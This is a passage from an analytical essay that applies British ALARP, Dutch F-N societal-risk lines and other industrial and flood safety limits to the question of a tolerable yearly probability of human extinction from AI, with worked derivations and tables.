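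The figure is too high for large risks because of the limits on what people can afford, but it may also be too low for a different reason. People who say what they would pay to protect themselves normally assume that their families and everyone else will live on, so we can infer little from their answers about what they would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once.

### What an economist would spend

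An economic model can deal with the affordability problem by giving society a budget. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the chance of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that Jones sets at ten years. Spending lowers it with diminishing returns:

extinction risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

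Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending and α is how effective the spending is. As the person spends more, they have less left to consume and each further dollar of lost consumption reduces their welfare more, so the recommended sum can never exceed their income.

In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over the decade and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which brings the risk down from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

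| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one further population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk between zero and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although he doubts that this was the optimal amount.

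The model's weak point is that nobody has measured how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones's random draws for this number cover almost the entire range from none of the risk to all of it. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for the answer itself.

It also shows how much stricter ALARP can be. If the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent and everything else stays at the baseline, the first dollar buys about 30 cents' worth of safety, so Jones would spend nothing. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would require a developer to spend that dollar, because the cost is only a little over three times the benefit.

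### Delaying a system, or not building it

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A regulator applying ALARP would also have to consider delay. Asquith listed time as one of the sacrifices, so if a safeguard needs another year of testing, a developer can count that year as part of the sacrifice.

HSE limits what the developer can claim for that year. If production is only deferred, a company may count the lost interest and some extra operating costs, but not the production itself, because oil left in the field while engineers work on a platform can still be extracted afterwards. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, a developer that postponed £10 billion of income by a year could claim £350 million in interest. But an AI model may lose its value faster than oil. If a rival takes the customers during the delay, that income is lost rather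 than deferred, so a developer in a close race can claim more than one with no competitors.

HSE's guidance suggests that ALARP does not require giving the system up altogether. Its older guidance for chemical sites tells operators to ask what more they could do to reduce the risk, and notes that only a minority will find nothing left short of closing the plant. This treats closure as the point where no ALARP measures remain. HSE's general guidance states more explicitly that if a company could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without a particular design, HSE could not use ALARP to stop the business by rejecting that design. It could only ask how to make the design safer.

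What ALARP requires then depends largely on how one describes the business. A company that sells programming help may be able to do so with a weaker or more restricted model, and a regulator could require one. But if the company says its purpose is to build a machine more intelligent than any human, the dangerous capability is the essence of the business. HSE adds that such cases are rare and that there are usually several ways to achieve the same end. Still, it would be perverse if a developer could weaken its legal duty by stating a more dangerous ambition.

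People might also die during a delay from diseases that the AI could have cured, and many developers would put this loss first. HSE's checklist doesn't count such losses as costs because they don't fall on the company. The rule on transferred risk might cover them. Under that rule, a company should not adopt a safety measure that introduces greater dangers than it prevents. HSE's example is scaffolding that protects passers-by from falling objects but exposes scaffolders to a fall. The rule doesn't fit a delay well, because a delay leaves patients with a danger they already face rather than introducing a new one.

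The benefits to the public are more clearly relevant to whether the risk should be tolerated at all, and they can matter a lot to that decision. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Under the British framework, that calculation would not settle the matter, because benefits cannot normally make a risk above the upper limit tolerable.

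### ALARP cannot rescue an intolerable risk

A developer may have done everything reasonably practicable and still pose too great a risk. HSE's checklist states that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify intolerable risks. UKOPA likewise says that a company may not carry on an activity whose risk is above the upper limit unless it reduces the risk immediately, though it thinks pipelines are unlikely to exceed that limit.

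In Jones's baseline, the risk remaining after a decade of optimal spending is 0.67 per cent. Spread evenly over the ten years, that is about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly seven times the British limit for a member of the public. Even unlimited spending would leave 1 in 2,000 a year, because half of the original risk can't be removed. A regulator applying the British limit would therefore have to stop the activity, barring exceptional reasons, even where an economist could call the level of spending optimal.

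### If the severity is infinite

Safety engineers usually assess a risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues write that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite, given the scale of the harm". They argue that ALARP eases this problem because the person responsible for the risk may release the system once further measures to reduce that risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

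The formula gives the opposite result. If the severity is infinite, any measure that lowers the probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards until it found nothing else that reduced the risk. This is the standard of physical possibility that Asquith distinguished from reasonable practicability. The safeguards also can't be ranked, because one that halves the risk and one that reduces it by a trillionth both have infinite benefit.

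A more charitable reading is possible, because Feakins and colleagues say only that the severity appears infinite and don't write the test as a formula. In practice, a developer might judge the remaining probability "insignificant", to use Asquith's word, and stop reducing it. To do that, the developer must either put a finite value on extinction or ignore probabilities below some level. Either choice solves the problem, but ALARP provides no method for making it.

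With a finite value, the test at least gives a point at which the developer may stop adding safeguards. Eight billion deaths at £2 million each come to £16,000 trillion. With D at 10, a safeguard that costs £1 million a year is grossly disproportionate if it cuts the yearly probability of extinction by less than about 1 in 160 billion. One can object that this calculation leaves out future generations, or that nobody can estimate such a probability.

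Feakins and colleagues let the "risk owner" or duty-holder choose between accepting a remaining risk and spending more to reduce it. In Britain the company also makes the first judgement, but HSE may challenge it, and the courts have the final say on whether the company complied with the law. If nobody checked the developer's answer, ALARP would amount to the developer's own opinion that it had done enough.

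### Too vague to be useful?

A critic could fairly say that "reasonable" means very little without established good practice to define it. Britain's railways have run for two centuries and have detailed accident records, yet their regulator, ORR, reported in 2025 that the industry tested reasonable practicability inconsistently. A year later, ORR described improvements, including an online course and an updated cost-benefit tool from the industry's safety body. But such a tool needs data, and AI developers have no record of extinctions from which to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

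Defenders of ALARP can reply that a fixed limit lets a company stop once it has met the number, while ALARP makes it keep looking for further safety measures. ALARP's vagueness need not favour the company, because the company has to prove that a measure is grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's guide says that if a company is too uncertain about a measure's benefit to decide, it should turn to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is not a sufficient reason for leaving the measure out.

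This reply is mostly right, but it can be overstated. HSE lists as a fallacy the idea that ALARP requires companies to raise standards continually. Companies must review new methods from time to time, but they need to adopt one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate, and they may relax their controls if sound evidence shows that the hazard is smaller than they thought. At the scale of extinction, the cost test would exclude few safeguards, since almost any with a measurable effect would be worth its cost. The permission to relax controls could matter more. A developer might treat several years without a catastrophe as evidence that its safeguards were excessive, although one would expect several such years even if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000.

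ALARP does not cap the risk that remains. HSE accepts that an old plant may be more dangerous than a new one even when both comply, because improvements cost more to add later. Similarly, two AI developers could both satisfy the test while one posed a hundred times the risk of the other, if the safer one had found cheaper or more effective safeguards. A regulator also needs a frequency limit to specify how rare an accident with a given death toll must be.

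## How do the Dutch limits treat accidents that kill many people?

Under the Dutch limit, accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at a chemical plant at most once in 100,000 years. For each tenfold rise in the death toll, the maximum frequency falls by a factor of 100. Officials first set this limit for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. They could approve a plant that exceeded it if they gave good reasons.

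### From gas tankers to a national policy

The Netherlands is short of land, and many of its chemical plants are close to people's homes. In 1975 the country debated whether to let supertankers carry liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the period, people imagined vapour clouds exploding with the power of an atomic bomb, which created a demand for numerical estimates of the risk. Explosions at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975 added to that demand. The Dutch company DSM owned one plant and part of the other, and the damage was far greater than experts had expected.

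Before 1953, the Dutch usually built dikes slightly higher than the last flood. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people that year, the government based dike heights on the statistics of storm tides, which meant accepting that no dike is absolutely safe. In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, used this policy to derive a risk figure for industry. The coast was to flood at most once in 10,000 years, and a flood would kill about one resident in 1,000, so a resident's risk of dying in a flood was 1 in 10 million a year, which he considered negligible.

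Two large studies then tried out the new methods. One covered the industrial area around Rotterdam and followed the British survey of Canvey Island. The other, which the research organisation TNO completed in 1983, dealt with LPG and used three measures of risk: the average number of deaths, the probability that an accident kills a person at a given place, and the probability that an accident kills a given number of people. TNO did not say whether the risks were acceptable, because that also depended on economic and environmental questions outside its analysis, but its figures still became part of the public debate.

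In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, Jongejan (2008) traces the later policy to *Premises for Risk Management*, a paper the government presented to parliament in 1989. The policy rested on calculated probabilities, whereas some other countries, including Germany, judged a plant by what would happen in a reference accident.

### A binding limit and a reference value

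In 2004 the External Safety Decree made the limit on individual risk legally binding. For homes, schools and hospitals it was 1 in a million a year, a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for the public. Dutch assessors imagine an unprotected person who never leaves one spot, so they can map a contour around each plant where the risk equals the limit. Authorities had to refuse a permit for a new building or a change to a plant if it would leave a home, school or hospital inside the contour.

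Jongejan reports that the number goes back to two cancer researchers who needed a figure for "negligible risk". The American environmental agency adopted a less strict version of their figure, and regulators elsewhere copied it. The number is about 1 per cent of the yearly death rate in the age group least likely to die.

*The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of how to apply these limits to floods, explains that Dutch law set no limit on societal risk, only a reference value. An authority that wanted to allow a plant above that value had to justify its decision, taking account of matters listed in the decree, and the courts refined what counted as a proper justification. The authority also had to justify any increase in societal risk that stayed below the value. This duty falls on the public authority that grants the permit, whereas in Britain the company has to show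 that its risk is ALARP.

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the decree in January 2024. Under the decree, an AI system with a yearly chance above 1 in a million of causing human extinction would have broken the binding limit everywhere, because the contour would have enclosed every home on Earth. Below that level, the societal line would have been the only numerical obstacle, and an authority could have decided that the benefits justified crossing it.

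### The line and its units

The line for hazardous plants is

F = 10⁻³ / N² per year

for each establishment. It allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. At 50 deaths the limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's 1 in 5,000. The comparison flatters the Dutch somewhat, because HSE regards a risk above its figure as intolerable and the Dutch figure is one that an authority may exceed. If the line continued to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

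The government used the line for LPG stations, then extended it to every site covered by the European directive on major accidents. A filling station and a large chemical works therefore faced the same limit. One of Jongejan's main objections is that the cost of reducing risk can differ greatly between such sites.

Interim rules from 1996 set a separate line for roads, railways and waterways that carry dangerous goods, at F = 10⁻² / N² a year for each kilometre of route. Jongejan calls it "seemingly more lenient" because it applies per kilometre rather than per establishment. A 10-kilometre route could have a hundred times the allowance of one establishment, but it also passes many more people. Neither line limits the total risk from all the plants and routes in the country.

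The results also depended heavily on the analyst, and different analysts' risk contours for the same plant could imply risks orders of magnitude apart. The government therefore prescribed a single model that left little room for interpretation. This made permits more consistent, but it was harder to reflect the details of a particular site, and any error in the model would affect every calculation.

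### Where the square comes from

One reason for using N² rather than N comes from a method that the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed in 1985 and the Delft engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to TU Delft, they began with risks that people already accept. They assumed that accident statistics result from a long process in which society has balanced risk against benefit, so what people find acceptable can be inferred from the statistics.

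The statistics suggest that people accept much higher risks when they choose an activity and benefit from it. The method expresses this with a policy factor, β:

| Activity | Yearly risk of death | β |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Driving a car | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Living with floods | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Living near a factory or LPG station | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

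The limit on individual risk is β × 10⁻⁴ a year. For societal risk, the method starts with the whole country, because many small local risks could add up to a national total that society would refuse. The national limit is

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the yearly toll tends to stray from its average. The factor k sets how much weight the spread receives, and its proposed value is 3.

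Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Each causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. With k = 3, the left side of the formula is 0.31 for the first hazard and 3.01 for the second, so the rarer and larger accident uses about ten times as much of the national allowance.

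To obtain a limit for one plant, imagine M identical plants, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills exactly N people. If the plants' accidents are independent and rare, then for the whole country

expected deaths = MpN

standard deviation ≈ N√(Mp)

For rare disasters the expected deaths are tiny compared with the standard deviation, so we can leave them out. The national limit then becomes

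kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ C / N², where C = [100β / (k√M)]²

The standard deviation is proportional to the death toll and to the square root of the probability, so an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely to keep the standard deviation the same. Without the standard deviation, the limit would be p ≤ 100β / (MN), a line with a slope of 1.

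With β = 0.03, k = 3 and M = 1,000, C is (3 / (3√1,000))² = 1/1,000, which is the official Dutch figure. The national allowance is then 100 × 0.03 = 3. If all 1,000 plants were exactly at their limit, the totals would be:

| Deaths per accident | Limit for each plant, per year | Expected deaths per year, all plants | Standard deviation | Expected deaths plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
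| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 | 3.001 |

The small excess over 3 comes from leaving out the expected deaths. The third column shows that, because the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, it permits only a hundredth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 people as from accidents that kill ten.

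The derivation reproduces the official line only if the policy factor β for a factory is 0.03, but the table of policy factors gives 0.01. Because β is squared, using 0.01 would make the line nine times stricter. The number of plants is a round figure, and doubling it would halve each plant's allowance. The derivation shows what someone would have to assume to justify the line, but not that those assumptions are right.

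It also depends on the plants failing independently. If a common cause made all 1,000 fail together, the standard deviation would be MN√p instead of N√(Mp), and C would have to be one in a million, making each plant's limit a thousand times stricter. Chemical plants in different towns seldom fail together, but copies of one AI model share the same faults, so a limit derived from independent accidents would be too lenient for AI models.

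There is also no record of extinctions from which to infer what people accept. A regulator could still choose a β by deciding how voluntary and beneficial the risk from AI is, but would have to do so by analogy with other activities.

### Public shock and the critics

The simpler, official reason for the steep slope is that one accident that kills many people can shock a nation, whereas many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed. Psychologists who study risk perception have found that the potential for catastrophe is an important part of what makes a hazard frightening. This argument doesn't fit extinction well, because nobody would be left to be shocked, although people might well dread it beforehand.

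Jongejan uses characters from *The Simpsons* to give an economic reason for having societal limits. Mr Burns owns a power plant that endangers Homer Simpson's house. If the two men could bargain without cost, they would agree on the most cost-effective precautions, perhaps turning the house into a bunker. But the other residents of Springfield also care whether Homer is safe, and a private bargain would ignore them, so large accidents would be more likely than the town as a whole would want. This is a good reason for the government to demand more safety than the two men would choose, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 2.

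*Risk is more than just a number* (1996), by the Health Council of the Netherlands, the Dutch government's scientific advisers, repeats a conclusion from a report the year before that the inverse-square limit "is not justified on empirical grounds". The committee thought it unclear how far the line reflected public perception. It also considered the number of people killed within a short time an inadequate measure of the social disruption that follows a serious accident, which societal risk was supposed to represent. The government still kept the line for years afterwards.

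The Council also objected more broadly that a rule forbidding everything above a number gives officials no formal way to consider an activity's benefits. This objection is stronger against the binding limit on individual risk than against the societal line, because an authority may exceed the societal line and so can take benefits into account.

The Council distinguished routine problems, such as choosing a filter for a ventilation shaft, from strategic ones. A problem becomes more strategic as its effects last longer and spread further, as knowledge about it becomes less certain, and as the activity matters more to society. The Council argued that standard methods cannot deal with strategic problems, such as global climate change, because they are generally unique. It suggested, among other things, erring on the side of safety, particularly where the consequences are irreversible. Extinction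 from AI would rank near the top on all four criteria, so the Council's reasoning is an argument against extending a line meant for filling stations to cover it.

Jongejan argues that people who want one societal line for every kind of plant are confusing "equity and efficiency". In his view, a limit on individual risk is a matter of fairness, so it makes sense to give everyone the same protection. Societal limits are a matter of efficiency, meaning how much safety society gets for its money, so the line should be stricter where safety is unusually cheap and more lenient where it is unusually expensive. He also points out an inconsistency in Dutch policy. The line for industry gives extra weight to large accidents, but the cost-benefit studies behind the flood defences counted 1,000 deaths in one flood as exactly 1,000 times as bad as one death.

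Jongejan was unsure whether the limits were too strict or too lenient overall. The government had originally weighed the costs of reducing risk against the benefits, but he doubted that this was enough to find the best balance. He cited a theory that government departments try to enlarge their budgets, which would suggest that they overspend on safety.

Jongejan acknowledges that his conclusions depend on judging policies only by their outcomes. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a danger on people without their consent could reject flexible limits even where they save money. He also left terrorism out of his study because fixed standards give only limited protection against people who intend harm. ONR similarly leaves out security threats.

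The efficiency argument could lead to a stricter or a more lenient limit for AI. If a developer could remove most of the danger for a small sum, Jongejan's approach would require a very low frequency. If the only effective measure were to abandon the technology, the approach might allow a higher frequency. That would be hard to reconcile with HSE's refusal to let benefits justify a risk above its upper limit.

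### The same test applied to floods

When the Dutch government began to revise its flood standards in the late 2000s, it asked whether the industrial limits could help. The existing standards set the high-water level that each stretch of dike had to withstand. They came mainly from cost-benefit studies of the 1950s and 1960s, which minimised the combined cost of dikes and flood damage without considering loss of life separately.

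In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (2010), Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues made a quick estimate of the societal risk in every "dike ring", an area that dikes and high ground protect from flooding. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* gives a fuller account. The estimate used the yearly probability of a flood in each area and the average number of people it would kill. The researchers estimated the deaths from the population, the share of the area likely to flood, the share of people who could leave in time, and a death rate among those exposed. That rate was 1 per cent on the coast, where the water can arrive with little warning, and 0.5 per cent along the rivers. They assumed that the probability of larger death tolls falls exponentially, which matched the three areas with detailed studies fairly well.

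To compare areas, the researchers found the lowest line with a slope of 2 that stayed above each area's F-N curve, and recorded its C. For a chemical plant exactly at the reference value, C is 0.001. The highest results for floods were far above that:

| Dike ring | Flood probability per year | Average deaths in a flood | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | 150 |
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | 103 |
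| Island of Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | 39 |
| West Brabant | 1 in 2,800 | 452 | 39 |

IJsselmonde would exceed the industrial line by a factor of 150,000. The line that TU Delft derives for floods, using β = 0.1 and 100 dike rings, is a more suitable comparison. It has a C of about 0.11, and IJsselmonde exceeds this line by a factor of roughly 1,400. The researchers called their estimates preliminary and thought them better for comparing areas than for measuring the risk in any one area. But even if the estimates were too high by a factor of 100, IJsselmonde would still be above both lines.

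Individual risk can be low where societal risk is high, as flooding in South Holland shows. A detailed study found an individual risk above 1 in a million a year in only 0.7 per cent of the area, so nearly every resident was within the limit that applies near factories. Yet the area had the second-highest societal risk in the country, because a single flood could reach so many people.

Floods also break the assumption of independence. In 1953 the sea broke through in about 140 places and flooded roughly ten of today's dike rings in one storm. Suppose that two areas each have a yearly flood probability P and would each lose N people. The country has a chance of 2P of losing N people if they never flood together, and a chance of P of losing 2N if they always do. Expected deaths are 2PN in both cases, so a line with a slope of 1 requires the same C for each. With the Dutch slope of 2, the separate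 floods require a C of 2PN² and the joint flood 4PN², so a common cause doubles the required C.

The researchers compared several ways to reduce the risk in South Holland. Stronger dikes could make floods ten times rarer, which lowers the whole F-N curve. Inner dikes that divide the area into compartments might halve the number of deaths, which moves the curve to the left. With a slope of 2, halving the deaths counts as much as making the flood four times rarer. Better evacuation would save people in many floods, but it couldn't remove the high-death end of the curve, because an evacuation can always fail. Any safeguard against AI that works only after something has gone wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, has a similar weakness.

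The government could use such estimates to set priorities, or it could treat them as reference values that it may exceed with good reason, or as legal limits. Legal limits work differently when the state itself provides the protection, because a court can overturn a local permit that ignores the rules for factories but cannot force parliament to pay for dikes. The researchers still thought legal standards valuable, since a failure to meet them is almost certain to be noticed.

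New standards that took effect in 2017 set a tolerable probability of failure for each flood defence, instead of a water level it must withstand. According to TU Delft, the proposals behind them considered individual risk, societal risk and economic cost, and used the strictest of the three. TU Delft's worked example assumes that one person in ten dies in a flood, so the individual limit allows a flood once in 10,000 years. The societal line is stricter than that if a flood would kill more than about 33 people.

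TU Delft does not say how much the societal line contributed to the final standards. The effect on the individual limit is clearer. In 2008 a national committee proposed applying the factory limit of 1 in a million a year to everyone behind a dike, and the researchers questioned whether that was feasible. In 2014 the government proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times more lenient.

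## What limit results when the lines are extended to everyone's death?

Extended to 8 billion deaths, the most lenient limit line permits extinction with a probability of about 1 in 27 billion a year, and the Dutch line about 1 in 64 billion trillion. None of the lines reaches zero. The limits on individual risk don't depend on the death toll, so they stay the same. HSE and the Dutch government chose these numbers for industrial plants. Applying them to extinction is only arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on choices that make little difference at the scale of a chemical works.

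### From 50 deaths to 8 billion

R2P2's anchor point is 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The world has 160 million times as many people as those 50. With a slope of 1, we divide 1 in 5,000 by 160 million, which gives 1 in 800 billion a year. With a slope of 2, we divide by 160 million again. The table uses powers of ten, so 10⁻¹² means one in a trillion.

| Rule | Working | Limit per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
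|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | Same at any death toll | 10⁻⁴ | 800,000 |
| British broadly acceptable level | Same at any death toll | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| Canvey Island, 1,500 casualties, slope 1 | (1/5,000) × 1,500 / (8 × 10⁹) | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 |
| Advisers' line for ports, 500 deaths, slope 1 | (1/5,000) × 500 / (8 × 10⁹) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| R2P2, 50 deaths, slope 1 | (1/5,000) × 50 / (8 × 10⁹) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
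| R2P2, 50 deaths, slope 2 | (1/5,000) × [50 / (8 × 10⁹)]² | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Dutch line for plants | 10⁻³ / (8 × 10⁹)² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The 1,500 casualties at Canvey included serious injuries, so the row for 500 deaths better reflects the same political judgement. HSE does not choose a slope in the paragraph of R2P2 that sets the criterion, and refers readers to another publication for ways to extend it to other death tolls. A slope of 1 is the more natural assumption because the advisers' line for ports had that slope.

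The limits at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁸. Taking the death toll into account, with R2P2's anchor and a slope of 1, lowers the limit by a factor of 80 million. Raising the slope to 2 lowers it by a further factor of 160 million. Replacing R2P2's anchor with the Dutch one, which is 500 times stricter at 50 deaths, lowers it by another factor of 500. The anchor, which is what Parliament discussed after the Canvey study, therefore affects the limit least.

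A small change in the slope matters when the line is extended this far. If R2P2's line had a slope of 1.1 instead of 1, the limit for 1,000 deaths would fall by about a quarter, which could easily be smaller than the error in a risk estimate. Somebody writing rules for chemical plants would therefore have no reason to care which slope was used. But the limit for extinction would fall by a factor of 6.6.

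The advisers on ports also drew a lower line, which HSE described in 1992, and regarded risks below it as negligible. It has the same slope as their upper line but is a thousand times stricter. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it gives a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion a year. HSE's broadly acceptable level of risk for an individual is 80 million times higher, so a risk of extinction could be trivial for each person and still be far above the lower societal line.

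### Why a limit line never reaches zero

On any line of the form F = C / N^a, where C is greater than zero and a is finite, F is positive for every finite death toll N of one or more, because N^a is then finite and positive. The line therefore permits some probability of killing everyone alive, whatever its anchor or slope.

The line approaches zero as the death toll N grows, and it falls below any positive frequency ε once N exceeds (C/ε)^(1/a). With R2P2's anchor and a slope of 1, C is 0.01, so the limit falls below 10⁻²⁰ once N passes 10¹⁸.

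F-N graphs usually have logarithmic axes, which have no zero. A regulator who draws a straight line on one has therefore set a tolerable frequency above zero for every death toll, perhaps without meaning to.

A line that gets steeper as the number of deaths rises also stays above zero, unless it becomes vertical at some death toll. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams used such a line in 1994. ANCOLD (1998), the committee's later guidelines, explains that the line came from a proposal for the nuclear industry, which no other jurisdiction was known to have adopted. As some evidence for the shape, the guidelines note that national accident statistics tend to steepen in the same way, because governments and companies spend heavily to prevent a repeat of accidents that kill many people.

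A limit above zero can still be very strict. Over a billion years, a hazard that stayed at R2P2's slope-1 limit would have about a 1 in 800 chance of ending humanity. At the Dutch limit, the chance would be about 1 in 64 trillion.

The expected deaths at the limit are C × N^(1−a). When the slope a is 1, this number doesn't depend on the death toll, so R2P2's line permits 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one a century, whether the accident kills 50 people or 8 billion.

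### What it takes to get a limit of zero

A regulator who wants to forbid any chance of extinction has to add something to the formula, such as a vertical cut-off at a death toll beyond which no frequency, however low, is tolerable. The line becomes such a cut-off as its slope becomes infinite, which is why the proof needs a finite slope.

Another option is to let N be infinite, which reduces the limit, C / N^a, to zero. Someone might argue for this on the ground that humanity could have an endless future, or that its loss would be infinitely bad. The drawback, as with infinite severity under ALARP, is that any activity with a conceivable chance of causing extinction would fail.

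The remaining option is to treat extinction as unacceptable however unlikely it is, in which case the regulator would not need a line. R2P2's clause about consequences that are too extreme would do this if taken literally.

### Where real lines stop

The Hong Kong Planning Department's guidelines for sites that store large quantities of fuel, chlorine or explosives show a vertical line at 1,000 deaths, to avoid disasters that kill more people than that. The line goes down only as far as a frequency of once in a billion years. If the cut-off also applied at all lower frequencies, Hong Kong would tolerate no chance of extinction.

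Hung and Lee, two officials at Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department, write in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (2020) that the Hong Kong rule stops at 1 in a billion a year because any lower frequency is "effectively non-credible". Assessors may leave such events out of further analysis, but if there are several, they must also check the combined frequency. An AI system with a 1 in 2 billion chance of causing extinction each year could therefore pass. At exactly 1 in a billion, the expected deaths would be 8 a year, which is 800 times what R2P2's line permits at a slope of 1, even though the Hong Kong rule looks like a prohibition.

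The cut-off suits its original purpose of keeping dangerous sites away from dense housing. Hung and Lee describe how the government replaced an explosives depot on Stonecutters Island, close to the city, with one in caverns at a bay with no land access. Through measures like this, the number of people exposed to an individual risk above 1 in 100,000 a year fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to none in 2000. A plant that can't kill 1,000 people because nobody lives near it meets the cut-off whatever its failure rate, but no site is remote enough to achieve this for an AI system that could kill everyone.

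A court case made it harder for risk assessors to ignore unlikely disasters. In 2002 the government approved an aviation fuel depot near a steel mill. The risk assessment recognised that a tank could lose all its fuel almost at once, and that the fuel could overflow the surrounding wall and kill people at the mill, but the assessors did not calculate this risk because they judged it extremely unlikely. The mill's owner challenged the approval and lost twice before the Court of Final Appeal cancelled the permit in 2006. Hung and Lee report that assessors must now analyse any accident more frequent than 1 in a billion a year, and can no longer omit one because they think it unlikely. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could not leave extinction out of its assessment merely because it considered extinction unlikely.

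According to Hung and Lee, the Netherlands uses the same frequency cut-off to decide which accidents are worth analysing. The Dutch line reaches that cut-off, 1 in a billion a year, at 1,000 deaths. If Dutch assessors may disregard anything rarer, the line has no practical effect beyond that point. The working limit for extinction would then be 10⁻⁹ a year, which is 64 trillion times more lenient than the 1.6 × 10⁻²³ given by extending the line.

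Other lines become horizontal. The revised chart in ANCOLD's guidelines covers dam failures with up to 10,000 deaths, and has a stricter objective for new dams and major enlargements than for existing ones. Engineers usually quote a floor of about 1 in 100,000 a year for existing Australian dams. Once the line reaches that floor, the limit gets no stricter as the death toll rises. The practical argument for a floor is that below some probability an owner can neither achieve nor demonstrate any further improvement. HSE reasoned similarly about nuclear plants in 1992, when it thought it unreasonable to demand that they withstand every imaginable natural event, such as the impact of a large meteorite.

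A floor of 1 in 100,000 a year allows few expected deaths when the number of people at risk is limited. For a dam that could kill 10,000 people, it amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. For human extinction, the same floor amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, and the societal limit is only ten times stricter than HSE's limit for one member of the public. Applying the Australian rule to AI would permit a large risk on the basis of what dam engineers can achieve.

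The limit for extinction depends heavily on how a rule treats the largest accidents. A proposal in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* would limit accidents with up to one death to about 1 in 1,000 a year, catastrophes with up to ten deaths to about 1 in 100,000, and "disasters" to about 1 in 10 million. The Dutch line gives the same three frequencies at 1, 10 and 100 deaths. But if "disasters" is the last class and has no upper limit, it includes extinction, and the Danish limit for extinction is 1 in 10 million a year, or 800 expected deaths a year. That is 6 × 10¹⁵ times the limit given by extending the Dutch line, although the two rules agree for ordinary accidents.

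A regulator can also use a method that sets no limit on extinction, either zero or positive. In Germany, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, officials choose a reference accident for each kind of plant and require a certain distance from housing. They don't estimate frequencies, and they don't consider larger accidents, such as the collapse of a tank.

### Counting people who have not been born

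The calculations so far count only the 8 billion people alive today. Suppose, for illustration, that we also counted 10¹⁶ future people. That is roughly how many people would live if the population stayed at its present size for another 100 million years, with lifespans of about 80 years.

| Rule | Limit with 8 billion deaths | Limit with N = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
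| Advisers' line for ports, slope 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| R2P2, slope 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| R2P2, slope 2 | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻³³ |
| Dutch line | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻³⁵ |

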